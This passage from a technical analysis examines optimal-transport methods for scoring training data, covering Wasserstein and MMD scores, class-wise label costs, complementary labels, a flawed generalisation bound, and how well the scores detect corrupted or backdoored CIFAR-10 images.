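The transport score keeps only the point gap. According to Zhu and colleagues, this is valid if the critic changes by order t^α with α > 1, a condition the Wasserstein distance does not meet. They conclude that scores based on potentials omit a term that matters.

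The envelope theorem shows that the condition is stricter than necessary. The old critic has the largest gap on the old data, so switching to the new critic cannot increase the gap there. The critic shift is the resulting decrease divided by t. The new critic has the largest gap on the new data, so its gain on the added weight must at least offset this decrease. That gain is t times the difference between the two critics' point gaps, so the critic shift lies between zero and that difference. If the new critic approaches the old one as t shrinks, at any speed, the critic shift vanishes.

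We can confirm this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance Zhu and colleagues prefer. Its critic changes in proportion to t, so α = 1 and MMD also fails their condition. Yet the influence formula they derive for it equals the point gap, up to a constant and a positive factor.

The Wasserstein distance can have several optimal critics, which makes scores from an exact solver unreliable. The point gap must be calculated with the new critic, and the solver may have returned a different one. For example, with validation points 0, 2 and 3, the solver might return the potentials (0, −1, −1) and a score of −0.5 for the point at 5, although adding mass there raises the distance at a rate of 2.5. Zhu and colleagues write that such scores can vary arbitrarily, but they are bounded, in this case between −0.5 and 2.5. The critic shift doesn't cause the problem, because for finite datasets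 and small t the new critic is one of the old optimal ones, so the shift is exactly zero.

This objection also does not apply to the method as Just and colleagues run it, since regularised potentials are unique. Zhu and colleagues object that the regularisation penalty biases the distance by an amount that grows with the dimension of the data and the strength of the penalty. Their bound is on the error in the total distance, and an error that is the same for every example would not change the ranking.

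Their experiment is more persuasive than their theory. They removed training examples one at a time, recomputed the distance, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by score. The top 100 examples by regularised potential included 60 of the top 100 by true removal, and the top 100 by their MMD score included 99. If the training set had 10,000 examples, as in most of their experiments, a random list of 100 would include about one. So the potentials contain a lot of information about the effect of removal, but 40 of their top 100 examples are wrong.

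This result is consistent with the envelope theorem, which covers only tiny changes in mass, whereas the experiment deletes whole examples. The order given by exact potentials also differed from the true order, as expected when potentials are ambiguous or change before the deletion is complete. Zhu and colleagues add that the order given by regularised scores doesn't match even the order of changes in the regularised distance. Curvature can cause this by making the prediction errors differ between examples. In the table of deletions at ε = 1, the errors are 0.097, 0 and 0.097. These are too small to change the order of three points, but similar errors could change the order in a large dataset, where many examples have nearly equal scores. Stopping the Sinkhorn algorithm too early or measuring the change in the plan's cost without the penalty can also change the order.

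The nearly perfect agreement for MMD follows from algebra. Let B_i be the average similarity of training example i to the validation examples, and A_i its average similarity to the other training examples. Zhu and colleagues' score for the features is B_i − A_i, and a low score marks a suspect example. With a Gaussian kernel, every example has a similarity of 1 to itself, and expanding the squares gives

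squared MMD after deleting i = constant + 2/(N − 1) × (B_i − A_i).

Because the constant is the same for every i, ranking examples by this score gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of deletion, for a training set of any size. Zhu and colleagues also state that the rankings match exactly, and they give an error of order 1/N² for the size of the effect.

A score can predict its own distance perfectly and still disagree with another distance about which example to delete. Take the training points 0, 1 and 5 and the validation points 0, 2 and 3 again, with the kernel −|x − y|, for which the same algebra works because every point has a similarity of 0 to itself:

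| Deleted point | None | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.17 |

Removing any point increases both distances, and removing the point at 0 increases them most. Removing the point at 1 or the point at 5 increases MMD equally, while the Wasserstein distance increases clearly less when the point at 5 is removed. The leave-one-out comparison doesn't show which distance is better at finding bad data, although Zhu and colleagues' score also came first in most of their tests on deliberately corrupted examples.

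## Comparing labels as well as features

The ground costs so far compare only embeddings, so shuffling all 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 would not change any score. Finding wrong labels requires the cost of moving a training example to a validation example to depend on their labels too.

### A distance between two classes

The simplest way to account for labels is to add a fixed penalty to the distance between two examples when their labels differ. But this treats all mismatches as equally serious, and it works only if both datasets use the same labels. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) needed a more general method in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, because they wanted to predict which existing dataset would be the best starting point for a new task, and one dataset might contain cars and the other dogs.

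One way to compare labels is to represent each one by the embeddings of all the examples that carry it. The distance between two labels is then the Wasserstein distance between their groups of embeddings. In a test on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, matching digits were mostly closer together than different ones, even though the program wasn't told which digits correspond. However, the USPS zeros were far from every MNIST digit. Comparing only the mean embeddings would take less computation, but it wouldn't distinguish a tight cluster from a ring centered on it, because both have the same mean.

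For a training example with embedding x and label y, and a validation example with embedding x′ and label y′, the ground cost is

C = d(x, x′) + c × W(y, y′),

where d is the distance between the embeddings and W(y, y′) is the Wasserstein distance between the training examples labelled y and the validation examples labelled y′. The weight c ≥ 0 comes from Just and colleagues, who call the resulting transport distance the class-wise Wasserstein distance. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi use no weight and add the p-th powers of the two distances, which for p = 1 is the same as setting c = 1.

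The computation has five steps:

1. Convert every image into an embedding.
2. Group the training examples by label, and do the same for the validation examples.
3. Solve one transport problem for every pair of a training class and a validation class, and store the distances in a small table (10 × 10 for CIFAR-10).
4. Fill in the large cost table by adding c times the right entry of the small table to each feature distance.
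5. Run the Sinkhorn algorithm on the large table and compute the scores from its potentials as before.

Without the small table, comparing two datasets of n examples would mean solving a new transport problem for every pair of examples, which would take up to about n⁵ log n operations. Storing the table keeps the extra work modest. Each pair of a training and a validation image belongs to exactly one pair of classes, so the 100 small problems for CIFAR-10 have 500 million costs in total, the same number as the large table.

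Alvarez-Melis and Fusi also offer a shortcut for large classes. It replaces each class with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, because the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians has a formula:

W₂² = |μ − μ′|² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½).

On samples of MNIST, the shortcut gave nearly the same dataset distance as the exact calculation, and it can never give a larger one. However, *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) criticizes the formula for using only the mean and covariance of each class. Suppose one class has half its examples at −1 and half at 1, while another has a quarter at −1.41, half at 0 and a quarter at 1.41. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives a distance of zero, but the true distance is 0.77. The shortcut is also slow for long embeddings, since it needs square roots of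 matrices with one row for each number in the embedding. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) says it still requires quite a lot of computation and lists newer variants, including one that projects the data onto lines, where transport only requires sorting.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose two classes, A and B, are each clustered tightly around one point in the embedding, and the two points are 8 apart. Let c = 1. A training image of class A is 1 away from the validation images of A and 9 away from those of B. If it is labeled correctly, its total distance to the A images is the feature distance plus the label distance, or 1 + 0 = 1.

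If the image is wrongly labeled B, matching it to the A images has a feature cost of 1 and a label cost of 8. Matching it to the B images has a feature cost of 9 and no label cost. The minimum total cost is therefore 9. If the validation potentials are all equal and ε is small, the image's potential equals this minimum, so the wrong label raises the potential from 1 to 9.

Now suppose the classes are similar, with a distance of only 2 between them, and the image is at a distance of 1 from the A images and 2 from the B images. If it is wrongly labelled B, its total distance is 1 + 2 = 3 to the A images and 2 + 0 = 2 to the B images. The smaller total is only 1 more than it would be with the correct label. A correctly labelled but unusual photograph at a distance of 3 from its own class would look worse.

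The label term is the same for every training example labelled B when compared with a given validation example, so it cannot by itself separate a real B from a mislabelled A. But it raises the transport cost of matching the mislabelled image to the validation images it resembles, which are labelled A. The image is then matched to validation images labelled B, and its distance from them in feature space adds to the total cost.

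### The weight c

The cheapest match for the mislabelled image costs the smaller of 1 + 8c and 9 when the classes are 8 apart, and the smaller of 1 + 2c and 2 when they are 2 apart:

| c | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 8 apart | 1 | 1.08 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Classes 2 apart | 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With c = 0 the label has no effect. For tight, clean classes, raising c above 1 has no further effect, because the image can always go to the class on its label. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from the image to B is at most the distance to A plus the distance from A to B, so at c = 1 no other route is shorter. Both terms are distances in the same embedding, so rescaling the embedding changes them equally and c = 1 keeps its meaning.

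Just and colleagues varied the weights on the feature and label distances on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels wrong. Equal weights detected the wrong labels best. Multiplying the feature distance by 5, 10 or 100 made detection worse, and at 100 it was about as good as inspecting images at random. A factor of 100 is equivalent to c = 0.01, where a wrong label in the first toy case adds only 8% to the cost, less than the natural variation between photographs.

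Multiplying the label distance by 10, 50 or 100 also made detection worse, which the toy case does not predict. They say that the features become neglected. This is probably because real classes differ in how far their training images lie from their validation images, even when the labels match. A large c magnifies these differences, so whole classes move up or down the ranking together, while the differences between images with the same label stay the same size. A very small c is also ruled out because the bound they prove on validation loss for this distance requires c to exceed a certain threshold.

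### Deer among trucks and cats among dogs

One of their experiments shows how much the similarity of the classes matters. They removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the list of labels and divided its 5,000 images equally among the other nine, so each received about 555 mislabeled images. When they removed deer, 94% of the first 500 images inspected in the truck class were deer. When they removed cats, only about 45% of the first 500 inspected in the dog class were cats.

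The paper describes the 94% as a share of all the deer, but 500 images cannot include more than 90% of 555 deer, so it must be the share of inspected images that were deer. A random selection from the truck class would contain about 10% deer. The score therefore did much better than chance even on the cats, but more than half of the images it flagged there were good photographs of dogs.

The deer resemble the first toy case, and the cats resemble the second. The embedding probably made things worse for the cats. Its network was trained on only 10,000 validation images and classified about 65% of clean training images correctly, so it would have placed many cats among the dogs from the start. A larger c would not help, because in the similar case the cost already reaches its maximum at c = 0.5.

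### Wrong labels also change the label cost

In the toy cases, the training group labelled B contains only B images. In practice, it also contains mislabelled images, which distort the distances used to detect them.

Suppose class A is at 0 on a line and class B is at 8, and a quarter of the training labels in each class are wrong. The training group labelled B then has three quarters of its mass at 8 and one quarter at 0. Its distance to the validation images of B is 2 instead of 0, and its distance to those of A is 6 instead of 8. The image from the first toy case, at −1 with the label B, is now at a combined distance of 1 + 6 = 7 from the A validation images. An identical image with the correct label is at 1 + 2 = 3. The label errors have reduced the difference from 8 to 4.

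Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, derive a general formula for this effect, although they use it for another kind of label. Suppose there are M equally common classes, a share q of the labels name the true class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The group with a given label is then a blend of two parts: a share α of the class it names, and a share 1 − α of an even mixture of all the classes, where

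α = (Mq − 1)/(M − 1).

In the two-class example, q = 0.75 and α = 0.5, which is exactly the factor by which the gap shrank. For ten classes with a quarter of the labels wrong, α is 0.72. To see why the factor carries over to the cost, take the squared distance between class means as the label distance. Let u_k be the mean of class k minus the overall mean. The mean of the group labelled k is then αu_k from the overall mean, and its squared distance to validation class m is

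|αu_k − u_m|² = α|u_k − u_m|² + (a term that depends only on k) + (a term that depends only on m).

The last two terms do not affect the transport plan, because every plan has the same row and column sums. The remaining term is the clean distance multiplied by α, which has the same effect as lowering c.

Raising c could compensate. In the two-class example, c = 2 restores the gap of 8. But the right value depends on the share of wrong labels, which nobody knows before cleaning. When both sets use the same labels, it is safer to calculate a table of label distances from the validation classes alone and use each training label only to look up an entry in it.

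Systematic labelling errors distort some label distances more than others. Many of the "letters" in RVL-CDIP are really memos, so the letter group lies too close to the validation memos, and matching a memo labelled "letter" to them adds too little to the total distance.

### Labels that name the wrong class on purpose

For ordinary labels, α is positive unless the labels are worse than random guesses. But some datasets use complementary labels, which name a class that the image does not belong to, such as "not a truck". People can often give one quickly even when they can't identify the true class, for example when a shape in fog could be a ship or an aeroplane. A complementary label is mistaken when it names the true class, and this is harmful because it trains the model to reject the right answer.

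Mai and colleagues studied how the method of Just and colleagues behaves when the training set has such labels. The validation set still has ordinary labels, so "truck" means "truck" there and "not a truck" in the training set. The formula for α still holds, but q is now the share of mistakes and is usually small. With ten classes and 4% mistakes, the training group labelled "truck" contains about 10.7% each of the other nine classes and 4% trucks, which makes trucks its rarest class.

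This leads to what they call the flip law. The label term has the weight cα, and α changes sign at a mistake rate of 1/M:

- Above 1/M, α is positive. An image whose label names its true class matches the validation set cheaply, so mistakes get low scores. (With complementary labels, a suspiciously good match is the warning sign.)
- At exactly 1/M, every training group is the same even mixture of classes. The labels drop out of the cost, and no score computed from it can find the mistakes.
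- Below 1/M, α is negative and mistakes get high scores, so the ranking is reversed.

The result at 1/M holds for any label distance, while the exact factor α holds only for squared distances between means. For the Sinkhorn-based distance in their own program, the sign changed at the same point, but the slope was about a third as large.

They tested the law on CIFAR-10 with artificial label mistakes. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen mistake scores lower than a randomly chosen correct label, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 is reversed. The embeddings come from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions without the CIFAR-10 labels.

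| Share of mistakes | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Class-wise cost and transport score | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| CAVA | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

In an experiment with only 25% mistakes, a common choice for artificial noise, the old method would have appeared to work reasonably well. Real mistakes are rarer. Crowdworkers who gave complementary labels to CIFAR images made mistakes at a rate of 3.98% in CLCIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 2.32% in CLCIFAR-20, which has 20. Both rates are below 1/M.

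The law is a rough guide for these human labels because it assumes that the correct labels are spread evenly over the classes, and people don't choose labels evenly. With embeddings from a network trained on the true labels, the old method did reverse the ranking, with probabilities of 0.08 on CLCIFAR-10 and 0.15 on CLCIFAR-20. With CLIP embeddings the probabilities were 0.76 and 0.62, so the ranking was weak but in the right direction.

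### The label margin

Mai and colleagues replace two parts of the method, including the label cost, which becomes 0 if the training label matches the validation label and 1 otherwise. This cost does not depend on the contents of the training groups, so those contents cannot flip it. A version that used distances between clean classes did about equally well.

They also replace the transport score with the label margin. Let f(k) be the potential that an image would have if its label were k, with the validation potentials held fixed. The margin is

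s = f(given label) − the smallest f(k) among all other labels.

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, ε is small and the validation potentials are equal. An ordinary picture of class A has a feature cost of 0.2 to the A images and 1 to the others. With the label A, its potential is 0.2. With the label B or C, its potential is 1, because matching it to the A images would cost more (0.2 + 1 = 1.2). If the complementary label is wrongly "A", the margin is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If it is correctly "B", the margin is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8.

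An unusual picture of A might have feature costs of 1.1 and 1.9. With the correct label "A", its potential is 1.1, higher than the 1 of the ordinary picture with a mistaken label, so the potentials rank the two images in the wrong order. Its margin is 1.1 − 1.9 = −0.8, the same as for the ordinary picture with its correct label. An unusual picture has a high feature cost under every label, and the subtraction removes the part that the labels share.

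This also gives a natural threshold at zero. Let p(k) be the share of the sum in the Sinkhorn update for f that comes from validation images of class k, before any label charge. With the charge, the images of the other classes are multiplied by r = exp(−1/ε), so

f(k) = (a term that is the same for every k) − ε log(r + (1 − r) p(k)).

A larger p(k) means a smaller f(k), so the margin is zero or negative exactly when the given label is the class with the largest share, whatever the rate of mistakes or the number of classes. The validation set therefore acts as a classifier. For example, the threshold flags an image labeled "not a truck" when the classifier would choose "truck". The classifier hardly depends on transport, since setting all the validation potentials to zero gave almost the same detection.

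Most flagged labels are mistakes even when the classifier is imperfect. Suppose 40 of 1,000 labels are mistakes and the classifier misclassifies 10% of images. It flags 36 of the 40 mistakes. It also misclassifies 96 of the 960 images with correct labels, but its wrong guess matches the class named in the label for only about one in nine of them, or 11 images. So 36 of the 47 flagged labels, or 77%, are mistakes. On CLCIFAR-10 with CLIP embeddings, this calculation gave an estimate of 72%, while the measured share was 87%.

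### Accuracy on CLCIFAR-10 and CLCIFAR-20

A mistaken complementary label is a correct ordinary label, so there are two things to do with the flagged images. One is to delete them. The other is to keep them and train on their labels as ordinary ones. Mai and colleagues tried both with 2,000 clean validation images and measured the accuracy of the trained model on other test images:

| Training data | CLCIFAR-10 | CLCIFAR-20 |
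|---|---|---|
| All images | 42.4% | 7.7% |
| Old method, flagged images deleted | 47.5% | 6.9% |
| CAVA, flagged images deleted | 80.0% | 10.3% |
| Old method, flagged images reused | 38.7% | 10.2% |
| CAVA, flagged images reused | 85.7% | 48.9% |

The old method did worse on CLCIFAR-10 when it reused images than when it deleted them, because reusing an image whose complementary label was correct teaches the model a false class. Deleting mislabeled images barely helped on CLCIFAR-20 with either method. The annotators for that dataset named some classes about twice as often as others, while the training method assumes they name all classes equally often.

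Most of the gain comes from the new label cost. On CLCIFAR-10 with CLIP embeddings and deletion, replacing the old cost with the new one raised the result from 42.8% to 71.4% with the transport score and from 41.2% to 79.1% with the margin.

The results in the table use an embedding network trained on the true labels of the same images it was used to check. With CLIP embeddings, which were not trained on those labels, reusing the flagged images gave 81.8% accuracy on CLCIFAR-10 and 41.7% on CLCIFAR-20. Training a model from scratch on only 2,000 images with clean ordinary labels gave 71.5% and 43.1%. So with CLIP, the 50,000 complementary labels added about ten points of accuracy on CLCIFAR-10 and none on CLCIFAR-20.

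## What a small distance says about a trained model

People delete suspect examples because they expect the remaining data to produce a better model. The transport calculation does not involve that model, so connecting the two requires a separate argument. Just and colleagues prove that if a model does well on the training set and the training set is close to the validation set, the model also does well on the validation set.

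### The bound on validation loss

The theorem covers tasks with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a model f whose output lies between 0 and 1. It states that

validation loss ≤ training loss + kε × W + 2kMδ,

where both losses are averages and

- W is the class-wise Wasserstein distance, with the ground cost d + c × (distance between the labels' groups)
- k is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the label or the prediction (k = 1 if the loss is the absolute difference between them)
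- ε is the model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves
- M is the largest size of a label or prediction, which is 1 here
- δ is the share of pairs that break a condition on the labels.

This ε has nothing to do with the regularisation strength of earlier sections, which plays no part in the theorem.

The condition, called probabilistic cross-Lipschitzness, is that a training example and a validation example rarely have different labels when they are close together. For each pair, a training label and a validation label are chosen with probability proportional to the mass the optimal plan sends from the first to the second. The pair then consists of a random training example with the first label and a random validation example with the second. It counts as a violation if the labels differ and the examples are less than 1/ε′ apart. A larger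 ε′ makes violations rarer, but the theorem requires c to be at least ε′/ε, so the label distance then needs more weight.

The paper's main text gives the last term only as "of order kM", without δ. With k = M = 1, 2kM is twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is informative only when δ is small.

### The proof and its gap

The optimal plan pairs training examples with validation examples and uses up all the mass on both sides. Both losses are therefore averages over the pairs. To compare the two losses within one pair, turn the training example into the validation example in two steps:

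1. Replace the features and keep the label. The model's output changes by at most ε × d, so the loss changes by at most kε × d.
2. Replace the label. The loss changes by at most k if the labels differ, and not at all if they agree.

Averaging over the plan gives

validation loss − training loss ≤ kε × (mean feature distance) + k × (share of mass that changes label).

The first term is the feature part of kεW. The remaining step is to show that the second term is at most the label part of kεW plus 2kMδ.

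For the mass that goes from training label 0 to validation label 1, a random pair from these two groups is a distance d of at least 1/ε′ apart unless it breaks the condition, so the label difference of 1 is at most ε′ × d. The average label difference is therefore at most ε′ times the mean distance between random pairs, plus a term for the pairs that break the condition. But W contains the distance between the groups under the pairing that minimizes it, which can be much smaller than the mean over random pairs.

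To get from random pairs to the optimal pairing, Just and colleagues set both labels to 0 in every pair that breaks the condition. The difference between these truncated labels never exceeds ε′ × d. They then use the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, which bounds the gap between averages over two groups. This step is invalid because the dual form needs functions of a single point, and a truncated label depends on the whole pair. The same validation example can keep its label of 1 when paired with a distant training example and get a 0 when paired with a near one.

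The theorem itself fails in a small example. Suppose ten training examples are at 0, 10, 20, …, 90, all labelled 0, and ten validation examples are at the same points, all labelled 1. The model always outputs 0, and k, M, c, ε and ε′ are all 1. The two groups have the same features, so the feature distance, the label distance and W are all zero. A random pair violates the condition only if both examples are at the same point, so δ = 0.1. The theorem bounds the validation loss at 0.2, but the loss is 1.

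The class-wise distance can miss wrong labels because its label distance compares the examples in each class and ignores the class names. If someone swapped every "cat" and "dog" label in a perfect copy of the validation set, the class-wise distance would still be zero. This design made sense for Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, whose datasets could have different labels. It is a weakness when both sets use the same labels, although it matters little when only a small share of each class is wrong.

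The theorem becomes true if the condition applies to pairs matched by the optimal transport plan instead of at random. In the small case, every pair then breaks the condition, so δ = 1 and the bound is 2, which is true but useless.

It is simpler to stop the proof after the second step. That inequality holds for every plan, so it also holds for the plan that minimises the cost "d, plus 1/ε if the labels differ". If W′ is the transport distance with this cost, then

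validation loss ≤ training loss + kε × W′,

with no condition on the labels and no δ. In the small case W′ = 1, and the bound equals the true loss. Mai and colleagues' label cost of 0 or 1 has the same form. The right penalty depends on the model's ε, however, and Just and colleagues wanted a distance that does not depend on the model. Kessler and colleagues, who corrected the theorem on regularised scores, rely on the bound as it stands.

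### Earlier transport bounds

Similar bounds come from domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one distribution and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on one person's mail and applied to someone else's. *Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) describes how researchers first used other distances for such bounds, including MMD, and then the Wasserstein distance.

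*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) bounds the error on the new data by the sum of the error on the old data, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features, a term for sampling error, and the lowest combined error any single model can reach on both sets. The distance ignores labels, so the last term has to account for them. Redko et al. warn that a small distance is not enough for low error on the new data, because the transport plan could move positive examples onto negative ones, and then no model would do well on both sets.

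Their sampling term also shows how much data such a guarantee needs. The term shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, but only once the sample is large enough. For ten-dimensional data and 95% confidence, the sample must exceed a constant times 20^12 (about 4 × 10^15) examples. The theorem of Just and colleagues has no sampling term, so when it is applied to two finite datasets, it covers the model's loss on those validation examples but not on new ones.

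Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, have no labels for the new data, so they use the model's predictions. For each pair of an old and a new example, their transport cost is a multiple of the distance between the features plus the loss between the old example's label and the prediction for the new one. Since label disagreement is part of the cost, their proof does not need to convert it into a distance between groups, the step where the later proof goes wrong. However, computing this distance requires a model. They also assume that one labelling function does well on both sets and rarely gives very different labels to two examples that the optimal plan pairs. Just and colleagues adapted that assumption to two labelling functions.

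### What the bound does not license

The bound can be true and still exceed the largest possible loss. If a model outputs 0 for one example and 1 for another at distance r, its ε is at least 1/r. With k = 1, kεW is then below 1 only if W is less than r. The training set therefore has to be closer to the validation set than the closest two examples for which the model outputs 0 and 1. In one test by Just and colleagues, W was 195.64.

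The model must also be smooth in the distance that the ground cost uses. If this is a distance between embeddings, two photographs with the same embedding must get the same prediction. A classifier trained from scratch on pixels need not meet this condition, so the theorem may not apply to the models people want to train after cleaning.

The bound compares two datasets for one fixed model. Deleting examples and retraining gives a different model, with a different ε and a different training loss. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound using MMD and conclude that pruning by their scores tightens a bound on error for any learning algorithm. Pruning does shrink the distance, but the losses in the bound also depend on the trained model, so the bound may not get tighter.

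Suppose the examples lie on a line, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the closest training examples of classes A and B. The table gives the number of examples at each position:

| Position | −4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, class A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Training, class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Validation, class A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation, class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

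With c = 1, the class-wise distance is 0.92. The potentials are 0 for class B, 2.8 for the A examples at −4 and 8.8 for the two A examples at 2, so the examples at 2 look worst. Deleting them lowers the distance to 0.50 but moves the boundary from 3 to 0, so the classifier gets the validation example at 1 wrong. Validation error rises from zero to 5%, while training error stays at zero.

### Distance plotted against accuracy

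Just and colleagues also support this with experiments. They mislabeled 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 15% of the training images in three datasets, STL-10, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each version, they computed the distance to a clean validation set and trained a neural network, using a different type of network for each dataset. On all three datasets, accuracy fell as the distance rose.

The experiment changed only the share of wrong labels, which affects both the distance and the model's accuracy. Any number that rises with label noise, including the count of wrong labels, would give a similar plot. The plot therefore confirms that the distance responds to wrong labels, but not that it would pick the better of two clean datasets or predict the effect of removing unusual images. Each dataset's distances were also rescaled to a common range, so the plot can't be used to estimate accuracy at a given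 distance.

A fairer test would vary several properties at once, such as size, class balance and variety. The distance doesn't account for size, because one copy of a dataset and five copies have the same empirical distribution, as do a large dataset and a small one with the same proportions.

### An exact duplicate

Just and colleagues present this as an advantage, since data sellers could otherwise earn more by copying what they have. They started with 5,000 training examples and repeated them up to five times. The largest change in the distance was 0.07, which occurred when some examples had more copies than others. Adding slightly noisy copies raised the distance by 0.98, or half a percent.

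They also argue that a seller cannot gain by copying only the most valuable example, because the imbalance would increase the distance. This isn't always true. With training points 0, 1 and 5 and validation points 0 and 2, the distance is 4/3. A second copy of the point at 0 lowers it to 1, and further copies leave it at 1. The copies reduce the weight of the bad point at 5, and this outweighs the imbalance.

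An example and its copy always get the same score, so a duplicate of a good example also scores well. The score can still help find errors, but it doesn't identify redundant examples. Someone who wants a smaller dataset should first remove duplicates by comparing the training examples with one another.

### A correct but hard example

The two A examples at 2 are correctly labeled and lie near the boundary. They get the highest scores because most of class A is far away. A user looking for wrong labels loses little if a person checks these examples and keeps them. But automatically deleting the top of the ranking removes the examples that determine the boundary.

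Removing good examples does little damage if the dataset has plenty of similar ones. Just and colleagues removed the worst-ranked 15% of a clean set of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy stayed fairly high and above what the other scoring methods achieved. None of the removed images had been deliberately corrupted, so the result shows that the method discards good data with little loss of accuracy.

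An embedding that places all of class A close together would lower these scores, but could also hide B examples mislabeled as A. The label margin of Mai and colleagues also helps. It does not flag the points at 2, because their nearest validation example, at 1, is also labeled A. Without that example, the nearest would be a B, and the margin would flag them too.

### A group missing from the validation set

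Suppose all the photographs show dogs, and 10% of the training photographs were taken at night. In the embedding, night photographs are 5 away from day photographs. If the validation set has only day photographs, every night photograph has a potential 5 higher than the rest, and deleting them all brings the distance to zero. This is consistent with the bound, because a model trained on day photographs may do well on this validation set, but the model may still do badly on night photographs.

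Adding a few night photographs to the validation set does not solve this. If they make up 5% of the set, half of the night mass in the training set still has to move to day photographs, so all the night photographs keep a potential 5 higher, like the surplus cats in the earlier example. Once their share passes 10%, the day photographs have the higher potential, again by 5. The validation set therefore has to contain the right groups in roughly the right proportions, and someone has to decide what those are.

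That can be useful. When Just and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 frogs and 2,500 images of each other class, removing the worst-ranked images improved accuracy. But they list fairness among the goals that the method cannot yet accommodate, and a small group of people missing from the validation set would be treated like the night photographs. Kessler and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately assemble a harmful validation set so that the scores favour dangerous training data.

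Unbalanced transport makes the proportions matter less. It lets a plan use more or less of an example's mass than the example has, at a price. Suppose only the training side is flexible and the price is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the masses used and the original masses. The plan then uses the mass a_i × exp(−f_i/τ) of example i, so it can halve the weight of a night photograph if the potential rises by 0.69τ. The table adds one badly blurred day photograph, which is 3 away from the clean ones, and sets τ = 1:

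| Potential | Day | Night | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transport, 0% or 5% night in validation set | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 5% night | −0.05 | 0.69 | 2.95 |
| Unbalanced, 0% night | −0.10 | 4.90 | 2.90 |

Ordinary transport ranks good photographs taken at night as worse than the blurred photograph. Unbalanced transport corrects the order if the validation set has some night photographs, even in the wrong proportion. If it has none, the order stays wrong because the night photographs are far from every validation example. A very small τ would also let the plan leave out bad examples with almost no penalty, which weakens their effect on the distance.

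### A planted example close to clean data

Here the user wants a planted example to score high, but one right next to a clean example with the same label gets almost the same low score as its neighbour.

Poisoned data is not necessarily this close to the validation set. In one attack that Just and colleagues tested, the attacker blends a picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs and leaves the "frog" labels alone. The blending moves the pictures away from ordinary frogs, which the score can detect. Many backdoor attacks also change the label, which raises the label cost. A small trigger on a correctly labelled picture is harder to detect. An embedding network trained only on clean validation images has not been trained to respond to the trigger, so the picture's embedding may hardly change.

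The validation loss does not reveal the backdoor either, because no validation example contains the trigger. The bound can therefore hold for a model that an attacker controls, even when the distance and the loss are both small.

A broader validation set would help only if it included inputs with the trigger, and the user usually doesn't know what the trigger is. A different embedding is more promising. A network trained on the suspect data may have learned to respond to the trigger, so its embedding could separate the planted examples from the clean ones. But this loses some of the independence from the training data that made the validation-based embedding attractive, since the network may also have learned the wrong labels. Unbalanced transport makes no difference, because an example close to clean data can be matched over a short distance, whatever the penalty for leaving mass unmatched.

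## Experiments on finding corrupted examples

Just and colleagues tested the transport score on CIFAR-10, where it usually found more of the bad images than competing methods did. Other groups have since run similar tests with smaller validation sets, different embeddings, and text as well as images. The score has mostly continued to detect noisy features well, but it has done much worse at detecting wrong labels.

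### Four kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10

Just and colleagues corrupted the 50,000 training images in four ways:

- Backdoor: they stamped a small square on 2,500 images and changed the labels to "airplane", so that a trained model would call anything with the square an airplane.
- Feature collision: they blended one cat picture into 50 frog pictures and kept the "frog" labels, so that the model would take that cat for a frog.
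- Noisy features: they added strong white noise to 12,500 images.
- Wrong labels: they gave 12,500 images random classes.

Every method got the same 10,000 clean validation images. The baselines were random removal, influence functions, nearest-neighbour Shapley values, and two versions of TracIn, which tracks how the loss changes whenever training uses an example. Shapley methods that retrain the model many times were too slow to run on 50,000 images.

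| Test | Bad images | Images removed | Share of bad images found | Share a random choice would find | Bad images among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 2,500 | 10,000 | at least 80% | 20% | at least 20% |
| Feature collision | 50 | 11,000 | 80% | 22% | 0.4% |
| Noisy features | 12,500 | 15,000 | 100% | 30% | 83% |
| Wrong labels | 12,500 | 25,000 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The last row uses a validation set of only 2,000 images. With 10,000 images, the best competitor found about as many wrong labels at that budget, and the transport score found more.

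The score did best on noisy features. Strong noise moves an image far from every clean one, and the potential measures roughly that distance. Just and colleagues report that when they added noise to a quarter of the 60,000 MNIST digits, the first 14,000 images ranked by the score contained all the noisy ones. A quarter would be 15,000 images, so one of these numbers must be slightly wrong.

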